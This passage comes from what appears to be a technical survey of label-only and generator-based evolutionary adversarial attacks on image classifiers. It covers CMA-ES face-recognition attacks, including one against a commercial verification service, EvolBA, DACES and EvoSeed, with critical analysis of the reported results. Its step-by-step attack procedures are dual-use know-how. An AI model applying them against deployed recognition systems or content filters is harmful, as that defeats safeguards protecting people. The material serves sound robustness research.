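Suppose a generation has four candidates at distances 2, 3, 5 and 6 from the original image, and the classifier mislabels only the last two. The candidate at distance 5 ranks first. If the classifier mislabels all four, the candidate at distance 2 ranks first, and the search correctly moves closer to the original. That candidate also ranks first if the classifier labels all four correctly, but following it then leads the search away from the boundary. An infinite penalty on correctly labeled candidates removes this bias but makes all four tie in that case.

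Starting from a misclassified image avoids this problem, but with many variables, a random step almost never brings the image much closer to the original. For example, a colour image of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values. If it is at distance d from the original, a random step of length 0.1d typically moves it only 0.0005d towards or away from the original, while the sideways part of the step adds about 0.005d to the distance. A step of length 0.01d reduces the distance about 17% of the time, but by very little. Even with the best step length, halving the distance takes about 129,000 queries, assuming every candidate stays misclassified.

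Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, prove an upper bound on the chance that a random step succeeds:

P(success) ≤ 4λ_max d² / (σ² λ_min² n²),

where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix C. They conclude that one success takes on the order of n² samples. This holds if σ stays fixed relative to d. If σ shrinks in proportion to d/n, successes are common again, but each one achieves almost nothing.

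These attacks add a pull towards the original image to each random step. Each candidate is x + z + μ(x₀ − x), where x is the current image, x₀ the original, z the random step and μ the strength of the pull. With μ = 0.01 and a random step of length 0.1d, where d is the distance from x to x₀, nearly every candidate is about 0.5% closer to the original than x is. The attack then queries the classifier only to check whether the label is still wrong.

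### One candidate at a time on faces

Dong and colleagues built their attack on the (1+1)-CMA-ES, which keeps one candidate, as the (1+1)-ES does, but also adapts a covariance matrix. They made this matrix diagonal. Each query works as follows:

1. Draw a random step on a grid of 45 by 45 colour cells, which has 6,075 values.
2. Keep a twentieth of these values and set the rest to zero. Values with a larger variance in C are more likely to be kept.
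3. Enlarge the step to the full image by bilinear interpolation and add the pull towards the original.
4. Submit the result, and accept it if it is misclassified and closer to the original.

After each success, the algorithm updates an evolution path p and the variances c_i:

p ← 0.99p + √(0.01 × 1.99) z/σ

c_i ← 0.999c_i + 0.001p_i²

The variance grows for values that recent successful steps have repeatedly changed in the same direction. A version of the one-fifth rule adjusts the strength of the pull, μ, by multiplying it by exp(P − 1/5), where P is the recent success rate. If half the candidates succeed, μ increases by 35%.

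The tests used three face-recognition networks, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace. A dodging attack tries to stop the network from recognising a person and starts from random noise. An impersonation attack tries to make the network accept one person as another and starts from a photograph of that other person. Dong and colleagues report the mean squared change per value, and the table gives its square root, the typical change per value. The table's figures are for dodging attacks on ArcFace, averaged over 500 pairs of photographs. The optimisation attack estimates gradients of the distance to the boundary.

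| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary attack | 0.053 | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.0040 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.155 | 0.126 | 0.039 | 0.0048 |
| Optimisation attack | 0.122 | 0.073 | 0.051 | 0.0099 |
| Label-only NES | 0.374 | 0.197 | 0.152 | 0.122 |

The paper reports that after 5,000 queries, the evolutionary attack's distortion is about one thirtieth that of the next best method. Distortion here is the squared change to the image, so the typical change is about a sixth as large. The Boundary Attack, a random walk along the decision boundary, nearly matches the evolutionary attack after 100,000 queries. Label-only NES does badly because it must first estimate a probability from labels. With 25 queries per estimate and 40 estimates per gradient, one update takes about 1,000 queries.

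The covariance matrix contributes the least to this result. With 10,000 queries per dodging attack on ArcFace, the mean squared change fell as each part was added:

| Version | Mean squared change |
|---|---|
| Fixed round cloud, every value separate | 0.00042 |
| With adapted variances | 0.00038 |
| Also changing a random subset, all values equally likely | 0.00030 |
| Choosing the subset by variance | 0.00026 |
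| Also on the 45 by 45 grid | 0.000052 |

Adapting the variances reduced the squared change by about 10%, while using the coarser grid reduced it by 80%. The learning rate probably does not explain the small effect of adaptation, because if a fifth of the queries succeed, the algorithm makes about 2,000 updates, which replace 86% of each variance. A 15-by-15 grid sped up progress even more but ended with larger perturbations.

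The paper sets σ to 0.01 times the L2 distance d, which cannot be correct as written. With 37,632 separate values, a random step would have length 1.94d, so no candidate could be closer to the original, however strong the pull toward it. The versions that use neither a coarse grid nor a random subset still worked, so the code presumably scales its steps differently.

Dong and colleagues also tested the commercial face-verification interface of Tencent's AI platform. They ran impersonation attacks on ten pairs of photographs, with up to 10,000 queries each. The typical change was 0.050 for the evolutionary attack, 0.128 for the Boundary Attack and 0.131 for the optimisation attack, while label-only NES found no adversarial image. The evolutionary attack's change was about eight times as large as in impersonation attacks on ArcFace with the same query budget.

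The Tencent interface returned a similarity score, which Dong and colleagues converted to a yes-or-no answer by counting scores above 90 as a match. The test shows that their attack works on a deployed system, but a real attacker could have used the scores. The researchers also chose the threshold themselves, and a company using the service might set a different one.

### People as judges of similarity

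An attack that minimises distance also needs a distance measure. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019) have people judge similarity. If CMA-ES gives all selected candidates equal weight, it needs only the selection itself, so a person can choose the most similar images without scoring them. The program shows the original next to the current candidates and blacks out any that the classifier still labels correctly. The user picks the ones that look most like the original, and CMA-ES samples the next generation from these.

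Asking a person is practical only if the search needs few generations, so Salamati and colleagues first tested how few were enough with an ordinary norm, the average absolute change per value. Each generation had four candidates, two of which were selected, and the search ran for 180 generations, or 720 queries. CMA-ES found an adversarial example for all 100 handwritten digits tested, with an average change of 3.1% of the brightness range. A genetic algorithm with the same fitness and number of queries had an average change of 16.9%. A tree search that also used confidence scores had an average change of 2.2% but succeeded on only 89% of the images.

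CMA-ES also succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image tested, with an average change of 1.0%, and on 97.3% of traffic signs, with an average change of 4.2%. These networks were small, and the CIFAR-10 network labelled only 72.3% of ordinary test images correctly. The query counts are therefore weak evidence of how many queries an attack on an ImageNet classifier would need.

When a person chose among the candidates in place of the norm, a search with 180 generations required 180 rounds of choosing. A shorter version adjusted only three numbers, which set how much to darken the red, green and blue channels, and took three rounds of 20 candidates each.

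To check whether people agree about similarity, Salamati and colleagues asked 20 participants to pick the five most similar images from sets of up to 20. Each participant's picks differed from the group average by an average of 0.73 images out of five, while picks made using the norm differed by 1.18. People therefore agreed more with each other than with the norm. But this experiment did not test whether human guidance produces better adversarial examples. Salamati and colleagues thought the human-guided images looked closer to the originals, but they call this judgement subjective.

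They also attacked digit networks trained to keep the same label throughout an L∞ neighbourhood of width ε around each training image. A one-step gradient attack limited to the same ε succeeded on 0% of images at ε = 0.02 and 36.7% at ε = 0.2. CMA-ES succeeded on 46.7% and 83.3% at the same two values. The two attacks' rates are not comparable, because CMA-ES was not limited to ε and any misclassified image that a person could still read counted as a success. The CMA-ES results show that protection against small L∞ changes does not cover every change that leaves a digit readable, but they do not show that the training failed within its own bound.

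Salamati and colleagues added a bisection step, which other label-only attacks use in a different form. Once CMA-ES finds a misclassified image, the program takes the pixel value that has changed most, moves it halfway back to the original, and checks the label. On handwritten digits, with L∞ as the distance, this reduced the average largest change from 58% of the brightness range to 22%. The initial 58% was high because CMA-ES had run for only three generations.

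### EvolBA's search along the boundary

Labels are most informative near the decision boundary. Far from it, the attacker can predict the label for almost every query. At the boundary, small random steps get the original label about half the time, so each query provides close to one bit of information.

Tajima and Ono (2024), in *EvolBA*, use separable CMA-ES to exploit this. Ordinary CMA-ES would move the mean towards the best candidates, which are the ones closest to the original, and soon cross into the correctly labelled region. EvolBA instead repeats the following steps, working on all 150,528 values of an image:

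1. Start from random noise and use binary search to find the boundary on the line between the noise and the original.
2. Draw 117 candidates very close to this point, with σ = 0.001, and query each one.
3. Add up the steps to the misclassified candidates, with more weight on those closer to the original, and subtract the steps to the correctly labelled ones.
4. Move in the resulting direction by d/√t, where d is the distance to the original and t is the generation. Halve the move until the new image is misclassified.
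5. Use binary search towards the original to return to the boundary. If the new point is further from the original than the old one, try again with a shorter move.

The third step resembles an NES estimate but uses labels instead of scores. Tajima and Ono acknowledge that it also resembles HopSkipJump, an earlier attack that estimates the direction of the boundary from labels. They tested EvolBA against HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack on 50 images. The table gives mean L2 norms of the perturbation for the basic version of EvolBA.

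| Network | EvolBA, 10,000 queries | HopSkipJump, 10,000 queries | EvolBA, 30,000 queries | HopSkipJump, 30,000 queries | Boundary Attack, 30,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 6.51 | 5.70 | 3.09 | 3.28 | 3.86 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.78 | 5.82 | 3.52 | 3.07 | 4.28 |
| Inception-v3 | 3.70 | 41.15 | 1.85 | 31.48 | 2.05 |
| Vision transformer | 6.71 | 6.23 | 3.08 | 3.37 | 3.65 |

HopSkipJump was ahead on three of the four networks after 10,000 queries, but only on ResNet-50 after 30,000. EvolBA's final advantage on VGG-19 and the vision transformer is less than 10%, which may not be meaningful with only 50 images. Its lead on Inception-v3 is large because HopSkipJump failed there. The Boundary Attack also did well on that network, so the images were not unusually hard. HopSkipJump may have become stuck far from some of the original images, which would raise its mean sharply, but Tajima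 and Ono do not report medians.

EvolBA can also start from a fractal instead of random noise. It replaces more and more of the original image's fine detail with that of a fractal until the label changes. The resulting image is much closer to the original than random noise is. On Inception-v3, the mean norm after 2,000 queries was 12.15 with the better of two fractals, compared with 21.54 with random noise. By 30,000 queries the benefit had largely disappeared, and on ResNet-50 the fractal starts gave slightly worse final results than the random one.

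A second option, the jump, mixes fractal detail into the current image partway through the search, to help the search escape a region where it has stopped improving. Preliminary tests favoured an early jump, after 1,000 queries. In the main experiment, jumping changed the final mean norm by at most 0.13.

Adapting the variances seems to matter little, as in the face-recognition attack. Tajima and Ono tried learning rates c_μ from 0.00001 to 0.4 on ten images, and the final mean norm stayed between 2.19 and 2.48. At the lowest rate, the attack replaces less than 1% of each variance within 30,000 queries, so the search distribution stays nearly spherical. The mean norm at that rate was 2.39, only 9% above the best.

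### How DACES finds and uses misclassified candidates

DACES (Decision-based Attack via CMA-ES), which Duwe and colleagues presented at a workshop in March 2026, uses a full population and starts from the original image. It runs separable CMA-ES on a coarse grid and enlarges the result by nearest-neighbour interpolation. For ImageNet, the grid has 16 by 16 cells and 768 variables.

DACES handles identical labels in the first generations by widening the search. It holds the mean at the original image and multiplies σ by a fixed factor after every generation in which at least 95% of the candidates keep the correct label. Normal CMA-ES updates begin once that share falls below 95%. Duwe and colleagues state that one misclassified candidate out of 23 is enough, but 22 correct labels out of 23 is 95.7%, so the rule as printed requires two.

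In the tuned version, σ starts at 0.085 and grows by a factor of about 1.5 per generation. If σ is in pixel-value units, the first perturbations have an L2 norm of about 33, and two increases raise this to about 74. An image of uniform random noise is typically at an L2 distance of at least 112 from any photograph, so DACES begins its refinement much closer to the original than an attack that starts from noise. A growth factor that is too small wastes queries before the attack reaches the boundary, while one that is too large makes the first misclassified image needlessly distant from the original.

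The second addition saves queries after the first misclassification. The attacker can sort the candidates by distance for free and needs labels only to apply the penalty. The closest candidates matter most, because they have the largest weights in the update and are the most likely to have crossed back into the correctly labelled region. DACES therefore chooses how many to query by how close the search seems to be to the boundary:

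| Situation | Candidates queried | Share of generations |
|---|---|---|
| The closest candidate has never had the correct label | 1 | 0.6% |
| The closest candidate has had the correct label at least once, but fewer than 75% of the closest six have it now | 6 | 61.6% |
| At least 75% of the closest six have the correct label | All | 37.8% |

DACES assumes that every candidate it does not query is misclassified. This is reasonable while the population is far from the boundary, but when the assumption is wrong, a correctly labelled image gets a good rank. The rule in the third row limits these errors by having the attack query every candidate once most of the leading ones have crossed back over the boundary. The attack can later return to querying six candidates, but never to querying only one.

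The shares in the table come from a version with bilinear enlargement and 21 candidates per generation. They imply an average of 11.6 queries per generation. A budget of 30,000 queries therefore lasts about 2,580 generations instead of 1,428, the 80% increase that Duwe and colleagues report.

DACES did worse at nearly all query budgets when it queried the whole population every time. This change did more harm than removing either the initial search or the automatic tuning. Without the initial search, the attack failed to find any adversarial example for up to three of the 200 images. After 10,000 queries, the version without the initial search and the version without the tuning each performed about as well as full DACES. These tests used one random seed.

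No test held the variances fixed, so it is unclear how much the covariance adaptation contributes. DACES does run long enough to learn the variances. With 768 variables, the default learning rates of separable CMA-ES give the variances a memory of about 200 generations, and the attack runs for more than ten times as long. Most of the score-based CMA-ES attacks stopped long before they could learn much about the covariance.

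### What the area under the curve measures

Duwe and colleagues compared DACES with four other label-only attacks: HopSkipJump, CGBA, the Triangle Attack and the (1+1)-CMA-ES of Dong and colleagues. CGBA searches for the boundary along semicircles, and the Triangle Attack uses the geometry of triangles to find closer adversarial images. All attacks were untargeted and were allowed 30,000 queries for each of 200 correctly classified images per network. The DACES results are averages over ten random seeds.

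The main measure is the area under the curve of perturbation size against queries,

AUC = Σ q_i ‖δ_i‖₂,

where δ_i is the perturbation at step i, and a lower value is better. The paper calls q_i "the number of queries at step i". If this meant the running total, late queries would count for much more than early ones. But the published values fit an ordinary area, in which q_i is the number of queries used in that step. For DACES on ResNet-50, the area is 107,729. Dividing by 30,000 gives an average norm of 3.6, which is plausible for an attack whose median norm falls from 16.06 after 1,000 queries to 1.25 after 30,000.

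The ordinary area under the curve of perturbation norm against queries gives every query equal weight, but perturbations are much larger at the beginning. An attack whose norm is 30 for its first 1,000 queries adds 30,000 to its area, as much as it would add in 20,000 queries at a norm of 1.5. Halving the norm from 1.5 to 0.75 for the last 10,000 queries would reduce the area by only 7,500. A quick start therefore lowers the area far more than a small final perturbation does.

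An attacker who only wants the best image after 30,000 queries may rank the attacks differently from the AUC. On VGG-16, the (1+1)-CMA-ES has a 78% larger AUC than DACES but ends with a smaller median norm, 1.07 compared with 1.45. On ResNet-50, its AUC is twice as large as DACES's, but its final median norm of 1.36 is close to DACES's 1.25.

### DACES against its rivals on ImageNet

DACES has the lowest average area over the seven ImageNet networks. The networks marked "robust" are adversarially trained.

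| Network | DACES | HopSkipJump | CGBA | Triangle Attack | (1+1)-CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 107,729 | 122,970 | 377,780 | 191,133 | 213,668 |
| ResNet-101 | 114,174 | 129,996 | 435,364 | 203,052 | 217,533 |
| VGG-16 | 90,308 | 85,002 | 78,872 | 161,763 | 161,167 |
| Vision transformer | 214,425 | 218,035 | 103,177 | 380,992 | 379,982 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 170,432 | 244,118 | 286,838 | 305,901 | 331,156 |
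| Robust ResNet-101 | 185,084 | 363,201 | 714,723 | 334,938 | 292,567 |
| Robust VGG-16 | 142,120 | 139,026 | 128,073 | 222,726 | 190,376 |
| Average | 146,325 | 186,050 | 303,547 | 257,215 | 255,207 |

DACES performs best on the four ResNets and CGBA on the other three networks. On the vision transformer, CGBA's area is less than half that of DACES. By these figures, DACES is third on the robust VGG-16, behind CGBA and HopSkipJump, although the paper's text places it second.

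The average also depends heavily on the robust ResNet-101, where HopSkipJump and CGBA did especially badly. DACES's average is 21% below HopSkipJump's over all seven networks, but only 5% below over the four normally trained ones (131,659 compared with 139,001). Duwe and colleagues have a stronger case that DACES is consistent, since it never ranks below third, while CGBA ranks first on some networks and last on others. CGBA's area is nearly five times as large on ResNet-50 as on VGG-16, a far bigger gap than for any other attack. CGBA is sensitive to the curvature of the decision boundary, which may explain this gap, but the comparison does not measure curvature.

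DACES had an advantage because Duwe and colleagues automatically tuned its settings to minimise the same area measure on four networks, while the other attacks ran with their original settings. The tuning does not seem to have fitted DACES to particular images, since on four networks its average area for 800 further images was within 0.3% of the original result. The comparison would still be fairer if every attack were tuned in the same way.

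An ensemble test measures what DACES adds to the existing attacks by taking, for each image, the smallest perturbation that any attack found. The average norm is 1.44 with DACES in the ensemble and 2.26 without it. About two thirds of this difference comes from the robust ResNet-101. Over all 1,400 images, CGBA produced the smallest final perturbation 530 times, DACES 500 times and the (1+1)-CMA-ES 258 times. An attacker who can run several attacks therefore gains from including DACES, but would do worse with DACES alone.

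### Adversarially trained networks

The areas for DACES are 57% to 62% larger on the robust networks than on the corresponding normal ones. Part of this increase probably comes from their larger input images. The robust networks take 299 by 299 pixels and the normal ones 224 by 224, so the same change per value gives a 33% larger L2 norm. After dividing by this factor, the areas are only about 20% larger.

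Adversarial training hindered HopSkipJump more. The attack's area doubled on ResNet-50 and nearly tripled on ResNet-101, much more than the larger images explain, but CGBA's area was smaller on the robust ResNet-50 than on the normal one. Testing robustness with HopSkipJump alone would therefore overestimate how well this training protects the ResNets against label-only attacks.

### CIFAR-100 and running time

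The conclusion of the DACES paper claims the best average performance for ImageNet and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100 by itself, DACES is third:

| Network | DACES | HopSkipJump | CGBA | Triangle Attack | (1+1)-CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21,241 | 5,535 | 25,140 | 67,023 | 17,672 |
| ResNet-34 | 20,484 | 5,470 | 26,766 | 56,819 | 17,950 |
| VGG-16 | 20,212 | 6,338 | 24,065 | 60,979 | 19,719 |
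| Vision transformer | 101,338 | 127,058 | 52,114 | 156,501 | 307,931 |
| Average | 40,819 | 36,100 | 32,021 | 85,331 | 90,818 |

The claim holds only if the areas for all eleven networks are averaged together, which gives about 108,000 for DACES and 132,000 for HopSkipJump. The ImageNet areas are much larger and dominate that average. On the three convolutional CIFAR-100 networks, HopSkipJump's area is less than a third of DACES's, and even the (1+1)-CMA-ES does slightly better than DACES.

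The CIFAR-100 averages also depend mostly on one network, the vision transformer, which accounts for 62% of DACES's total and 88% of HopSkipJump's. This is why CGBA has the best average even though HopSkipJump does best on three of the four networks. DACES searched all 3,072 values of each image, four times as many variables as it searched on ImageNet, and kept most of the settings tuned on ImageNet. Either choice may have slowed it down.

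Duwe and colleagues also measured running time, which most studies of label-only attacks leave out. The table gives average seconds per image on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor:

| Attack | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| DACES | 25.0 | 23.6 |
| CGBA | 75.2 | 23.8 |
| Triangle Attack | 126.0 | 107.6 |
| (1+1)-CMA-ES | 300.5 | 169.2 |

HopSkipJump is missing because its code runs on CPUs. On a CPU, DACES took 4,332 seconds per image to attack ResNet-50, and HopSkipJump took 4,743.

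DACES was three times as fast as CGBA on ImageNet. The two were nearly tied overall on CIFAR-100, where CGBA was at least about twice as fast on the three convolutional networks but much slower on the vision transformer. A population helps DACES because a graphics processor can classify a whole batch of candidates at once, whereas the (1+1)-CMA-ES has to wait for each result before it can create the next candidate. These times apply to a classifier on the attacker's own machine. With a remote service, they would also depend on how quickly it responds and whether it accepts several images at once.

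## Searching the seed vectors of an image generator

The attacks in the previous sections alter a given picture. An attacker can also use an image generator to make new pictures and search for one that the classifier gets wrong. The evolution strategy then varies the seed vector, the list of random numbers from which the generator builds an image. Nguyen and colleagues took an early step in this direction by evolving pattern-producing networks instead of pixels, but most of their images showed no recognisable object. Modern generators are designed to produce realistic pictures of a chosen class.

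### A generator between the search and the classifier

A conditional generator G takes a seed vector z and a class or text prompt c, and returns an image

x = G(z, c).

With c set to "cat", each seed gives a different picture of a cat. The attacker runs the generator on their own computer, while the classifier remains a black box. The strategy proposes a seed, the generator turns it into an image, and the classifier scores the image. Only the last step uses a query. The fitness is usually p_c, the probability that the classifier gives to the requested class, which the search minimizes.

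A diffusion model's seed is the pure noise it starts from and removes in steps, guided by c. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Its seed, also called a latent vector, is usually a short list of numbers.

The seed can be much shorter than the image. A GAN for CIFAR-10 may use 80 numbers to produce 3,072 pixel values. Diffusion models in the Stable Diffusion family work on a compressed version of the image, so a 768 by 768 colour image, which has about 1.8 million pixel values, has a seed of 36,864 numbers. But a diffusion model that works directly on pixels needs as many seed numbers as pixel values, so searching its seeds involves as many variables as searching the pixels.

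The generator also changes which images the search can easily reach. Random changes to pixels look like static, while random changes to a seed tend to alter the object's shape, its pose or the background.

Searching seed vectors removes the usual reason to trust an image's label. A pixel attack starts from a photograph with a known label and limits how much each pixel can change, so the label should still apply. A generated image has no original photograph, and a small change to the seed can change many pixels a lot. If the prompt was "cat" and the classifier outputs "dog", the classifier may be wrong, which would make the image an adversarial example, or the generator may have drawn a dog.

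Researchers call adversarial images "unrestricted" when they are made without a limit on pixel changes. *Natural* adversarial examples arise from ordinary variation in the world. *VENOM* (2025), which presents another diffusion-based attack, treats them as a subset of the unrestricted ones. Some papers also use "natural" for images produced by a search.

### EvoSeed

Kotyan, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Free*, present EvoSeed, which runs CMA-ES on the initial noise of a diffusion model. It solves

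minimise F(G(z + η, c))_c subject to ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε,

where z is a random starting seed, η is the change to it, and F(·)_c is the classifier's probability for c. The numbers in z come from a standard normal distribution, so ε = 0.1 allows each to move by a tenth of its typical size. This ε limits the seed and says nothing direct about the pixels. Its purpose is to keep the image faithful to the prompt. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found seeds all over the space whose images could not be associated with c.

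An attack works as follows:

1. Pick a starting seed whose image the classifier labels correctly.
2. Draw a generation of changes η from CMA-ES, with an initial step size of 1, and clip every value to between −ε and ε.
3. Generate the images and query the classifier. Stop as soon as one image gets a label other than c.
4. Otherwise, update CMA-ES and repeat, for at most 100 generations.

The population size follows the default formula, 4 + 3 ln n, where n is the number of values in the seed. A CIFAR-10 seed has 3,072 values, which gives 28 candidates per generation, so an attack uses at most 2,800 queries. Kotyan and colleagues do not report the average number of queries, which must be lower because successful attacks stop early.

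The attack started from 10,000 seeds for each of four CIFAR-10 classifiers. The table gives the success rates with EDM-VP, a diffusion model that produces CIFAR-10 images. A second model, EDM-VE, gave rates within 0.7 percentage points of these.

| Classifier | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.92% | 91.91% | 97.03% |
| Trained to resist image corruptions | 67.86% | 87.73% | 94.15% |
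| Adversarially trained, L2 | 81.66% | 96.11% | 98.45% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 85.56% | 97.98% | 99.76% |

At ε = 0.1 the success rate was still rising after 100 generations, so a larger query budget would have raised it further.

The two adversarially trained classifiers were easier to fool than the standard one. Kotyan and colleagues suggest that these classifiers learned from a slightly shifted distribution of images. Adversarial training prepares a network for small pixel changes around its training images, and a new seed can change the pixels far more, so it is not surprising that the training gave no protection. It is less clear why the training made the classifiers easier to fool. Adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident, so the search may have had a smaller gap to close between c and the other classes. Fooling them may also take a more visible change to the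 object, in which case more of the successful images may have stopped showing c.

An attack can also succeed by a very narrow margin. In one example with larger images, the search lowered the classifier's confidence in "volcano" to 0.0175, and "parachute" became the top label at 0.02. This counts as a success, just as a confident mistake would. Kotyan and colleagues also show selected examples, without success rates, in which images found by EvoSeed pass content filters.

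*VENOM* reports that in earlier diffusion-based attacks, higher success rates come with lower image quality. EvoSeed's results show no clear trade-off over this range of ε. Kotyan and colleagues measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images. For attacks on the standard classifier, the FID was 12.62, 10.81 and 12.34 at the three values of ε. Unattacked images from the same model scored 4.18, so the attack did reduce image quality.

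### What CMA-ES adds to random search

Random search, the natural baseline, adds independent random numbers between −ε and ε to the starting seed and tries again until the label changes. Kotyan and colleagues ran it on 1,000 images with ε = 0.1. It succeeded on 57.10% of them against the standard classifier, 19 percentage points below EvoSeed, and on 49.60% against the L∞-trained one, 36 points below.

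The random search produced distorted images that were shifted towards white, with an FID of 126.94. The smaller sample may account for part of this high value, because FID rises when computed from fewer images, but it cannot explain the visible distortion. The search as described cannot explain it either. Uniform noise within ±0.1 has a typical size of 0.058 per seed value. EvoSeed's first generation clips much wider draws to the same bound, which puts 92% of the values exactly at ±0.1 and gives a typical change of 0.097. The random search should therefore have changed the images less than EvoSeed did, so Kotyan and colleagues probably ran a different version from the one they described. A random search that stayed within the bound might succeed less often, so this comparison does not give a reliable estimate of EvoSeed's lead.

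A learned covariance matrix can explain little of any lead CMA-ES has here, as in the attacks of Qiu and colleagues. At default learning rates, 100 generations replace only about 0.015% of the matrix.

The matrix still takes memory and time. Kotyan and colleagues report that CMA-ES handled seeds of 36,864 numbers in reasonable time but took too long on anything larger. For a seed of 36,864 numbers, the matrix has 1.36 billion entries and takes up about 5.4 GB in single precision. Separable CMA-ES would remove this limit with almost no loss.

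### Comparison with a gradient-based attack

Kotyan and colleagues also compared EvoSeed with SD-NAE, a white-box attack that uses the classifier's gradient to alter the numerical encoding of the prompt. Both attacks used Nano-SD, a small Stable Diffusion model, and the comparison covered 300 images.

| Attack and setting | Success on ResNet-50 | Success on a vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| SD-NAE, λ = 0 | 36.20% | 22.90% |
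| SD-NAE, λ = 0.1 | 38.00% | 25.33% |
| SD-NAE, λ = 0.2 | 42.00% | 27.33% |
| SD-NAE, λ = 0.3 | 42.00% | 28.00% |
| EvoSeed, ε = 0.1 | 35.50% | 30.59% |
| EvoSeed, ε = 0.2 | 50.00% | 46.33% |
| EvoSeed, ε = 0.3 | 63.67% | 54.67% |

They conclude that EvoSeed is better whatever the settings. That holds for the transformer, but on ResNet-50 EvoSeed at ε = 0.1 is below every version of SD-NAE. (The rates for λ = 0 and ε = 0.1 do not correspond to whole numbers of images out of 300, so those runs must have used a different number.)

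EvoSeed changes the noise and SD-NAE changes the prompt, so ε and λ have no common scale. A wider search in either could produce more wrong labels, but also more images that no longer match the prompt. SD-NAE may also not be the strongest gradient-based rival. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) reports a 79% misclassification rate for a method that adds momentum to the optimisation, and describes this as a 35% improvement on the best earlier method. The experiments differ, so this result does not show that the method beats EvoSeed.

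### Transfer between classifiers

Images found against one CIFAR-10 classifier often fooled the others. The table gives the success rates with EDM-VP.

| Images found against | Standard | Corruption-trained | L2-trained | L∞-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | 19.78% | 15.02% | 21.61% |
| Corruption-trained | 48.53% | – | 30.76% | 39.81% |
| L2-trained | 37.30% | 38.89% | – | 73.60% |
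| L∞-trained | 28.77% | 26.79% | 36.61% | – |

The paper's text reports a transfer rate of approximately 60% for the images found against the L2-trained classifier, but the three entries in that classifier's row average about 50%. The 60% probably includes the L2-trained classifier itself, which all of these images fool by construction, because including it raises the average to 62%. The 50% average also depends heavily on the L∞-trained classifier, which 73.60% of the images fooled, while the average over the other two classifiers is 38%.

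Kotyan and colleagues take high transfer as a sign of high quality. For generated images, it could also mean that the picture no longer shows the intended object. If a picture has stopped showing a cat, every good classifier will reject the label "cat", and the picture will seem to transfer perfectly.

### Evolving the latent vectors of a GAN

Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, searched the much shorter latent vectors of GANs, with 100 numbers for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 80 for CIFAR-10. Their genetic algorithm combines parts of two vectors and then adds random numbers to some of the values. It starts from random vectors and has no bound like EvoSeed's ε.

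They tested two fitness functions, both of which the search maximises:

f₁ = 1 − p₍₁₎

f₂ = (1 − |p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎|) + (1 − p_c),

where p₍₁₎ and p₍₂₎ are the two highest probabilities. The first rewards low confidence in every class. The second rewards a close contest between the top two classes and a low probability for the requested class. For an image that should show an airplane, they rank candidates like this:

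| Airplane | Bird | Cat | Label | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.01 | Airplane (correct) | 0.48 | 1.42 |
| 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.01 | Bird (wrong) | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.47 | Bird (wrong) | 0.52 | 1.97 |

Both functions give a better score to the first image, which the classifier gets right, than to the second, which it gets confidently wrong. They reward uncertainty more than misclassification, and f₁ does so more strongly. Only 27% of the 305,578 misclassified airplane images produced by the search with f₁ had a top probability above 0.5, compared with 74% of those produced with f₂.

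Nesmachnow and Toutouh stored every image that the search generated and report the share that the classifier mislabelled. This share reached 35% on digits and 75% on CIFAR-10, both with f₂, but it is not the attack success rate defined earlier. On digits, 300 runs produced 1.5 million images for each fitness function, or 5,000 per run. A run with 50 misclassified images therefore scores only 1%, even though an attacker who needs a single image has succeeded. A run that finds one misclassified image early and then generates thousands of near copies scores very high. On CIFAR-10, fitness levelled off within about 50 of the 400 generations, so many of the later images may well have been similar.

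The shares are therefore not comparable with EvoSeed's 97.03%, which is a share of starting seeds. They also vary widely between classes. With an equal number of images per digit, the share with f₂ was 72% for the digit 3 and 1.1% for the digit 9.

The measure is more useful for comparing search methods that generate the same number of images. Nesmachnow and Toutouh compared their genetic algorithm with a local search that changes one vector at a time and restarts when it gets stuck. The genetic algorithm produced 28% more misclassified digits and 36% more misclassified CIFAR-10 images. (The paper reports 21.64% and 26.65% because it divides the difference by the larger number.) Its lead was largest on the digit 6 (9,622 images to 3,711) and smallest on the digit 1 (31,555 to 29,029).

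CMA-ES would suit vectors this short, although the search that used them relied on a genetic algorithm. With 80 variables and default settings, CMA-ES would replace 63% of its covariance matrix after about 13,000 queries, roughly the number of images in one of the CIFAR-10 runs. EvoSeed did use CMA-ES, but its seeds are far too long for this.

### AdvFlow and the pixel bound

An attacker can use a generator and still keep the pixel bound. *AdvFlow* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2020) does this with a normalizing flow, an invertible network f that turns a latent vector into an image. Running f backwards on a photograph x gives the vector f⁻¹(x), from which f restores the photograph exactly. The attack runs NES starting from this vector, using a search distribution with a fixed width of 0.1 and 20 samples for each update of the mean. Before every query, it clips each pixel value of the generated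 image to within 8/255 of the photograph's. The result is an altered version of a known picture, so the original label is as trustworthy as in an ordinary L∞ attack.

A flow does not shorten the search, because the latent vector has as many numbers as the image. Its benefit is the shape of the perturbations. For a small change δ_z to the latent vector, the image changes by approximately

δ ≈ J δ_z,

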